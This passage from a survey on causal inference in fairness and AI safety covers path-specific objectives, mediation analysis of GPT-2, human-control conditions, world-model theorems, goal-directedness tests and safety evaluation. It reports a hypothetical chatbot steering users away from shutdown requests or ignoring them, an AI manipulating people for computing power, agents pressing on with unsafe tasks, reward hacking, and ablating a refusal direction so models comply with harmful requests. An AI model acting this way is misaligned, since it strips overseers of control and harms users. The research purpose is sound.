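The model reduces the average gap between men and women from 2 points to 0.72, but all of the remaining gap comes through the degree, a path that had no effect in the reviewers' scores. An auditor who considered degrees a fair criterion would therefore approve a model that penalises statisticians because many of them are women.

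### From unfair paths to path-specific objectives

Removing an effect along unfair paths requires deciding which paths are unfair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) does this by labelling variables. A resolving variable is one that the sensitive attribute influences in an acceptable way, such as the choice of department in the Berkeley case. A proxy is a variable that stands in for the attribute and should not affect the decision, such as a name. A sceptic can object to every path from the attribute to the decision unless it contains a resolving variable, while someone more lenient can accept every path unless it passes through a proxy.

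Proxies have a practical advantage. Nobody can randomly assign people a race, but researchers can send employers identical CVs with different names.

Deleting a proxy from the inputs may not remove its influence. Suppose a predictor adds up a proxy P and another feature X with weights λ_P and λ_X, and each unit of P raises X by β. Setting P to p then contributes (λ_P + λ_X β)p to the prediction. This is zero for every p only if λ_P = −λ_X β. If a name raises an interview score by 2 points and the score has a weight of 1, the name needs a weight of −2. As in the music example, the model needs the sensitive information to correct for its influence.

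Statistics about decisions and outcomes cannot replace this causal analysis. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can always determine whether an attribute affects a prediction along an unacceptable path. They show this with two causal graphs that can produce the same distribution, although only one has such a path.

Nabi and Shpitser use an invented example to show that hiring statistics can hide the effect of a criminal conviction. Employers in the example hire 6.0% of applicants with a conviction and 5.2% of those without. The rates are close because most of the applicants with convictions are men, whom the employers prefer. If a trial assigned convictions at random, the same employers would hire 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of people without.

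Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths. They propose to remove it by constructing a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real data in which the forbidden effect is zero or within chosen limits. They then make predictions from this distribution. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes the difficulty that new applicants still come from the unfair world. Nabi and Shpitser address this by first translating each new applicant's data into the fair world.

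Chiappa and Gillam instead correct each person's prediction by replacing values along the unfair paths with those a baseline attribute would have produced.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this kind of substitution to an agent's reward. It focuses on what it calls delicate states, parts of the world for which a reward is hard to specify and where deliberate attempts at influence can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should promote, but they may still want to stop it from manipulating people's beliefs.

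Write Z for the delicate state and ā for a default action. Instead of its ordinary expected utility, the agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

the utility of action a if the delicate state took the value it would have had under the default action. The default might come from a policy that the designers trust. If they cannot simulate such a policy, they can estimate how the delicate state would normally develop, or simply hold it at its present value.

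In the recommender example, let the default be a neutral post, which keeps users calm.

| Post | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polarising | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The ordinary objective favours the polarising post, but the path-specific objective favours the neutral one because it doesn't count the extra clicks that come from making users angry. In the graph for the path-specific objective, no path leads from the post through opinion to utility, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that such a path is also necessary for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally, under the paper's formal definition of intention.

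An agent that doesn't try to change something is different from one that tries not to change it. In another example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one.

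If the agent accidentally knocks the person into the river, though, it will take the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility often desirable, because the agent adapts to what has happened without having tried to cause it. But the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid the accident or help the person out of the river.

Other safety researchers have proposed penalising agents for changing their surroundings. A recommender penalised for every change of opinion would avoid posts that upset people, even when the upset is only a side effect. But it could also have a reason to hide news that might change a user's mind. The penalty makes opinion part of the path from decision to utility, so it can itself create an instrumental control incentive.

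Path-specific objectives avoid this but permit side effects. For example, if calm users would click on a polarising post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the system chooses that post even when its objective is calculated as if users stay calm, and every user becomes angry. A system that avoided changing opinions could choose the neutral post.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are already influenced in many directions. But they also note, as a counterexample, that the posts that interest a user most might happen to radicalise them.

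Their own experiment shows the problem. They used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in the topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random.

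The method also needs information that designers may not have. In Farquhar and colleagues' general model, experiments can identify path-specific effects only within a single time step. Designers can calculate the others in a simulation, but a reliable simulation of how people form opinions would be hard to build. They also have to choose the causal graph, decide what counts as delicate and observe the delicate state at least partly. The example of the two degrees suggests that if designers block the path through opinion but overlook a closely related variable, the unwanted influence may travel through that variable instead.

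Path-specific objectives seem to come less from fairness research than from a causal tool that both fields adapted. The fields did share some researchers, since Carey and Everitt had also worked with Chiappa on path-specific effects in the paper about fair labels. But Farquhar and colleagues take their definition directly from Pearl and do not cite the fairness papers by Kilbertus, Nabi and Shpitser, or Chiappa. They do cite a 2016 Alignment Forum post, older than those papers, in which Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent could ignore the effects of its actions through a chosen channel.

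### From gender bias to the inside of language models

The link is clearer for causal mediation analysis, which measures direct and indirect effects. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it to find which parts of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produce gender bias. The parts they treated as mediators were neurons, which each hold a single number, and attention heads, which carry information between words.

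Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 continues with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is roughly 93 here.

They measure the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while holding a chosen component at the value it had for "nurse". They measure the indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the sentence and giving the component the value it would have had for "man". If this alone makes "he" much more likely, much of the effect passes through that component.

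They repeated the neuron experiment with 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training. Changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. To test attention heads, they used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as one about a nurse who examined a farmer "because she" did something. Ten of the 144 heads together had as much effect as all 144.

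The neurons interact strongly, so the bias is harder to locate than these results suggest. When Vig and colleagues changed the neurons in small GPT-2 one at a time, the effects added up to 4.0. Changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Testing only individual neurons would therefore miss most of their combined effect.

Mediation analysis is easier in a neural network than in society. Nobody can observe how the same applicant would have fared with a different gender, but a researcher can run the same network on two versions of a sentence that differ only in gender. The network's computations also supply the causal graph, which is uncertain in society. These advantages largely remove two problems that limit both counterfactual fairness and path-specific objectives.

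Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the method from bias to factual knowledge. They credit Vig and colleagues with showing that mediation analysis suits language models, and Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Their version, causal tracing, compares three runs of a model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
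2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but return one internal state to its value from the clean run.

The restored state has a larger indirect effect when the third run recovers more of the correct answer's probability. Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points.

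They then looked at which components were responsible. At that position in the sentence, the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. To confirm this, they froze the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values and measured the remaining effect. This is a path-specific effect because it counts only the paths that avoid those layers.

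Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers store facts, and tested this by editing one of them, for example to make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their edits succeeded 99.8% of the time on a standard test. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded 99.6% of the time, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model originally stored the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

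Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, the general name for copying internal values from one run of a model into another. Instead of adding noise, researchers often use two ordinary prompts, as Vig and colleagues did with "nurse" and "man". Related interventions soon became part of safety research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the internal activations controlled refusal. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

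Patching shows where an effect travels, but not what the network computes there. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed addressing this with causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simpler causal model. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks certain neurons hold the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the values of those neurons with their values from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If such replacements keep giving the predicted answers, the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

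*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how much a successful match proves. In networks small enough to search thoroughly, the researchers found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network. The explanation a researcher finds may therefore be only one of many that fit.

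Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a stronger result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher must choose how to translate between a network's activations and the simple model's variables. The paper proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can match any network if this translation can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, an algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

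If changing an activation changes the output, the activation has a causal effect under that intervention. These findings don't challenge that, but they cast doubt on using the effect to explain how the model works. For example, a safety auditor who claims to have found the mechanism behind deception would need to justify the chosen translation and show that rival explanations fail the same tests.

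## What has the causal study of agents established since 2021?

To draw the influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives*, someone must already know which variable is the agent's decision and which is its utility. Researchers have since worked out how to identify both by experiment. They have also worked out the conditions under which a person stays in control of an agent, and proved that some agents must have learned a causal model of their surroundings. The last result matters because most of the methods described so far need such a model, and few people have one.

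### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would pick another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

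Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's best choice depends on both numbers:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
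| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Kenton and colleagues capture this dependence by giving each variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. The three mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the rule for placing the cheese. An ordinary intervention changes a variable in a single trial, for example by lifting the mouse into the left square. An intervention on a mechanism lasts for many trials, so the mouse can learn about it.

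The method then has three steps:

1. Hold all nodes but two fixed, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other changes. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, and so does changing the ice.
2. Find the decisions. Disconnect the mouse's choice from its effects, so that it lands in the same square whatever it chooses. It then has no reason to adapt to the cheese. A variable whose mechanism adapts only when the variable has effects is a decision.
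3. Find the utilities. Disconnect the mouse's position from the cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means to something else. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph, yet the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is. Getting the cheese is therefore the utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms and break ties in a fixed order. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their effects. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group, separate from those of other agents. The experimenter must also be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes, which is feasible in a simulated gridworld but not in a housing market.

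Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, which no longer changes. Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are also fixed after training, but a model can act differently when its prompt describes a change in the world, which looks like the kind of adaptation that defines an agent.

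Kenton and colleagues also found a problem in their group's earlier work. *Agent Incentives* had proposed rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. The recommender then has no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinion, according to the path criterion. But developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to posts, the data would change, then the predictions, then the recommender's policy, so the recommender is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way according to the mouse test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are trustworthy only when only decisions have mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms.

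*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the modeller's choice of labels can determine whether the algorithm finds an agent. In its example, which has the same causal structure as the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent if the modeller labels certain variables as mechanisms, but not if the modeller labels them as ordinary variables. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a scale based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it maximises some utility.

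### Three conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a highly capable chatbot that is rewarded in training for keeping people talking. It could steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or it could ignore a request to stop and open a new chat window.

They model this as a chain of events:

First action → Request → Second action → Shutdown → Human utility

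The AI chooses both actions. Write H = 0 if the person requests shutdown, S = 0 if the system and any subsystems it has created shut down, and I for what the person knows when deciding. U is the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. U_{S=0} is what that utility would be if the system shut down. There are three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down on request.
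- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U_{S=0} | I], then H = 0. The person requests shutdown whenever, as far as they can tell, they would otherwise be worse off.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Together, obedience, vigilance and caution guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. If the person requests shutdown, obedience means they get the utility of shutdown. If they don't, vigilance means they expect at least as much utility from letting the system run as from shutting it down. Either way, E[U | I] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | I]. Averaging over everything the person might know gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution means E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

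A numerical example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose half the users gain 1 from continuing the conversation, the other half lose 2, and stopping is worth 0. If the second group asks to stop and the chatbot complies, the average is 0.5. If the chatbot ignores them, or obeys requests but talks those users out of making any, the average is −0.5. Now suppose the chatbot obeys and deceives nobody, but has made users so dependent on it that stopping is worth −3 to each of them. The second group will let it run, because losing 2 is better than losing 3, and the average is again −0.5.

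The guarantee still allows the system to manipulate people if it does enough good to compensate. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The guarantee also holds only for a particular person, who has to supervise the system constantly. A system that works out for itself when to shut down would not need constant supervision, and if it is cautious, it also guarantees non-negative expected utility. But such a system can still manipulate the user and do the opposite of what they ask, provided that it guesses correctly when it should stop.

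A developer also cannot tell from the definitions how to build such a system. Carey and Everitt review three earlier proposals and, for each, find a simple case in which it fails. One of them, a kind of path-specific objective, removes any reason for the system to influence the person's request but gives it no reason to keep the person properly informed. Their own algorithm depends on measuring vigilance and caution, and both definitions refer to the person's utility, which AI developers find hard to specify.

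### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

In their 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues listed arguments for and against the view that AI needs causal models. In favor, they cited promising experiments, evidence from psychology and the idea that most changes in the world affect only a few mechanisms. Against it, they wrote that learning causal models is hard and that "SOTA [state of the art] doesn't seem to need them (?)".

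Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Someone who knows the agent's utility function can reconstruct the model by watching how the agent's decisions change.

Write σ for a change to the environment, π_σ for the agent's policy once it knows about the change, and π*_σ for the best possible policy. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not acting optimally. The theorem assumes that regret never exceeds some δ:

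E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every σ in Σ.

The set Σ contains all "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. It also contains all random mixtures of these. The agent's policies then determine an approximate causal graph and approximate probabilities P′ with

|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ),

where v is a variable's value and pa the values of its direct causes. The error bound γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An imperfect agent's behaviour may fail to reveal weak causal links.

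Suppose an agent guesses whether a patient has a fever and earns 1 for a correct guess, and an infection causes fever with probability 0.8. If we infect the patient, the agent guesses "fever", which shows only that the probability is above one half. To find the exact figure, we flip a biased coin. With probability q we infect the patient, and otherwise we make sure they have no fever. The agent knows q but not how the coin landed. The chance of fever is 0.8q, so a perfect agent switches its guess from "no fever" to "fever" at q = 0.625, where that chance reaches one half. From the value of q at the switch, we can calculate the probability that infection causes fever as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

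The same method gives the probability of fever without an infection. If that is 0.1, the difference from the probability with an infection shows that infection causes fever. We could not learn this from records of which patients have infections and fevers, because the records would look the same if fever caused infection. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so our estimate of the probability of fever with an infection would fall between 0.76 and 0.84.

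The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced cases such as those where a variable affects an outcome's spread but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find good policies under any of the distribution shifts the theorem covers.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect anything in the environment that matters to its utility. This assumption fits diagnosis but not treatment, and it excludes most of what people mean by an agent. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to mediation, the case where the decision does affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

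### From new environments to new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that act on their environment over many steps. The environment stays the same, but the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, for instance to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

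√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals with 51 subgoals bring the error down to 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one needs 101 subgoals to reach the same error. The proof again relies on forced choices. For example, we could ask a robot that will try a door ten times to aim for either at most six openings or more than six. Its choice would show which outcome it treats as more likely.

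An agent that optimizes only for the next step, by contrast, need not have learned these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about them.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and requires them to handle a narrower range of goals.

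The 2025 result covers a broader range of agents than the 2024 one, but its conclusion is weaker. The agent must be able to predict the results of its actions, but it may not know how variables that change at the same time affect one another. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

### Do the theorems apply to language models?

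The theorems apply to agents that have low regret under every local change to every relevant variable. Nobody has shown that a language model meets this condition, so the theorems don't establish that today's most capable models contain a causal model of the world. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes still has some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

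The word "contain" also overstates the proofs, which show only that an agent's policy carries enough information to reconstruct a world model. A giant table listing the right action for every situation would carry that information too, though it does no reasoning. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses a world model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Evidence that an agent uses a world model has to come from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite a small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match.

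The most worrying gap for safety concerns rare events. With a perfect agent and 51 subgoals, the error bound for an outcome with probability 0.01 is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore be very competent at ordinary goals and have almost no information about unlikely disasters.

Richens and Everitt hope that people can extract these models from capable agents and use them to apply causal definitions of harm, deception and fairness. This is only partly convincing, because the recovered model predicts the effects of interventions, which is generally not enough to establish whether a decision is counterfactually fair. The tests of the extraction methods also used very small simulated environments.

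So the doubt on the tutorial slide remains, but it is narrower. Developers may not need to build causal models, since a robust enough system would learn one in training. But the success of the best systems doesn't prove that they have learned one, and a safety researcher who wants to draw an influence diagram still needs a way to obtain the graph.

### How goal-directed are language models?

Experiments on language models have mostly used simpler tests than the mechanism interventions of *Discovering Agents*. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal in its prompt:

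goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

In one task, a model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has an error of around 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its mistakes. They use these to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the building task. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75.

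They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers as a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

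It is harder to say whether this reflects motivation. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be aiming for brevity instead. The models tested are also several generations old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies.

Other agents seem too persistent. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where a sensible assistant would stop or reconsider. On average, they showed an intention to continue regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability 80.8% of the time. The lowest rate was 63.3%, for Claude Opus 4. A model can evidently put too little effort into a task and still fail to question its instructions, so a single score for goal-directedness may hide the difference between these problems, which matters most to safety researchers.

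Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the mouse experiment. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs, so it had largely adapted to the change. But 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

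When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. An object that only looks like a goal can apparently distract the model from the real one.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish what a system's goals are. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or behave well because that serves some other goal. They therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid the model moved through, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is evidence that the model represents its task, but probes alone don't show that the model uses the information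 they recover.

### Causal assumptions in preference learning

Causal inference has a more direct use in the training of language models. Developers commonly show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that predicts their choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. They usually assume that a person prefers response y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

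*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats learning people's preferences from their choices as a problem of estimating causal effects. The prompt and responses are like a medical treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. We can infer what people would choose in general from their past choices only if nothing unobserved influences both which texts they see and what they prefer, and if every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

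The first condition fails when users write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. Suppose that 80% of experts and 20% of other people prefer the technical answer, and that experts write 90% of the specialised prompts. The data will show a 74% preference for technical answers to those prompts. If only half of the people who later ask such questions are experts, the correct figure is 50%. Developers can avoid this bias by assigning prompts to people at random, or reduce it by recording who is an expert and adjusting for that.

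Almost every dataset fails the second condition, since most texts appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoid this problem by assuming that a few underlying features, such as length, tone and accuracy, determine the reward. Developers then need data covering every combination of features instead of every combination of texts. If professional questions always get formal answers, developers can't tell from any amount of such data whether people want formality or just received it because of the topic.

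A reward model that scores answers on length rather than quality can train a language model to write long answers instead of good ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, address this kind of error by requiring that the predicted reward stay the same when an irrelevant variable changes. They report that this reduced several biases, including sycophancy, discrimination and a preference for length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly tries to minimise the influence of features that don't make a response better.

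This is close to counterfactual fairness, with the length of an answer in place of a person's race or gender. It shares the weakness that someone must decide which features are irrelevant. Extra length is irrelevant if it only adds repetition, but a patient asking about a drug's side effects may need the longer answer.

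## What have fairness and accountability researchers brought to safety evaluation?

Safety evaluation means measuring how likely an AI system is to cause harm. An evaluator can test the model alone, or also study the people who use it and the company that runs it. Fairness and accountability researchers, who mostly study systems already in use, have argued for studying all three. They have also brought in methods for checking whether a test measures what its name suggests.

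### Technical problems and real accidents

The 2016 agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the agenda's problems with failures outside the laboratory. Raji and Dobbe wrote it for a 2020 workshop but posted it online only years later.

One of these problems is safe exploration, or how a system can avoid doing damage while it learns. Carmakers face it when they collect data on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but they "rarely did so". Raji and Dobbe report that the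 US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

Their other example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but didn't. Carey and Everitt's guarantee of human control requires a vigilant human as well as an obedient system, and a driver who trusts the car too much won't step in when they should.

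The Uber case adds to the technical framing more than it refutes it. Better software could have prevented the crash, and "safe exploration" fairly describes the problem of testing unfinished cars among pedestrians. But reviewers who looked only at the technology would have found a human operator and a tool for monitoring operators, and might have judged the risk to be under control. Someone had to study the company to discover that managers rarely used the tool. Raji and Dobbe go further and attribute both crashes primarily to how people engaged with the safety features, rather than to how the features worked. That seems too strong for the Tesla crash, in which the collision warning and emergency braking both failed to activate.

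The agenda also covers negative side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase, and defines an accident as harm that the designer did not intend. Raji and Dobbe object that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it. Netflix, for example, released subscribers' records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and cancelled a later contest only after a privacy lawsuit. Other harms come from building a model, such as collecting millions of faces for facial recognition or paying people badly to label disturbing material. A better reward function wouldn't prevent any of this. An evaluation that begins with the finished model will miss the harms of building it. Whether those harms belong under "safety" is part of a wider argument over who defines the term.

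The third problem, scalable oversight, is how to supervise a system when checking its work properly takes too much time or money to do often. Raji and Dobbe's example is a cancer adviser based on IBM Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million. Because privacy law prevented the use of patient records, Watson was trained on medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Raji and Dobbe describe a drug that regulators approved in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases would not have been enough to change Watson's advice. This is a real weakness, but it can't explain the project's failure, because the hospital had broken with IBM by 2017.

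The Watson case fits the technical framing quite well because the system learned from a substitute for what its designers cared about. Raji and Dobbe add the option of not using machine learning for the task, which a technical agenda can easily overlook. Watson did better in genomics, where the data are structured and consistent.

They conclude that safety researchers should study errors in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory, and should check their account of the problems against real failures. They also conclude that safety researchers should ask everyone a system affects what counts as safe, instead of relying on the designers' intentions.

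These few cases give all three only limited support. Raji and Dobbe chose each one because it fitted a problem on the list, so the cases can't show how often accidents have organisational causes. Past failures also provide little evidence about harms that no deployed system has yet been capable of causing, which are the harms many safety researchers worry about most.

### Three layers of evaluation

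Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, offer a plan that would meet much of this criticism. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in the interactions between parts and people, and not only in broken parts. They propose evaluating a system at three layers:

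- Capability: what the model and its components do when tested in isolation, including what is in the training data.
- Human interaction: what happens to the people who use the system, and whether it works for them in practice.
- Systemic impact: how widespread use affects institutions, the economy and the environment.

Misinformation shows why evaluating only one layer isn't enough. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell.

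At the capability layer, an evaluator could measure how realistic a model's images are, or how many of its written statements agree with a source such as Wikipedia. But accuracy is a poor guide to whether people will be misled, since a genuine photograph with a false caption can fool many people and a fake video of a cat scuba diving fools nobody.

At the human interaction layer, researchers show people such material and measure whether they believe it or change their views. They can also test remedies. Experiments have found that labelling some content as fake can make people more willing to believe unlabelled content. A developer who tested only whether the labels were correct would miss this effect.

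At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or measure how much synthetic content circulates. One group studied Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by comparing activity across places with different levels of access to an AI system. If people stop writing answers there, a source of public knowledge may shrink even though no individual user has been deceived.

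Weidinger and colleagues then collected every evaluation of generative AI's social and ethical risks that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and 75% tested text. Only four covered audio and none covered video. Coverage of even the better-studied risks had large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of how models represent different groups of people, 17% dealt with links between occupations and two genders, and few considered disability, age, religion or social class. The collection will have missed some work, but probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

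Developers still rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks, with prompts chosen in advance. Only two looked for unanticipated risks. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A review of benchmarks can't show how many user studies evaluators run, so it provides little evidence about progress at the other two layers.

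Yu and colleagues suggest combining benchmark results with data on what people actually ask. Their formula is

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

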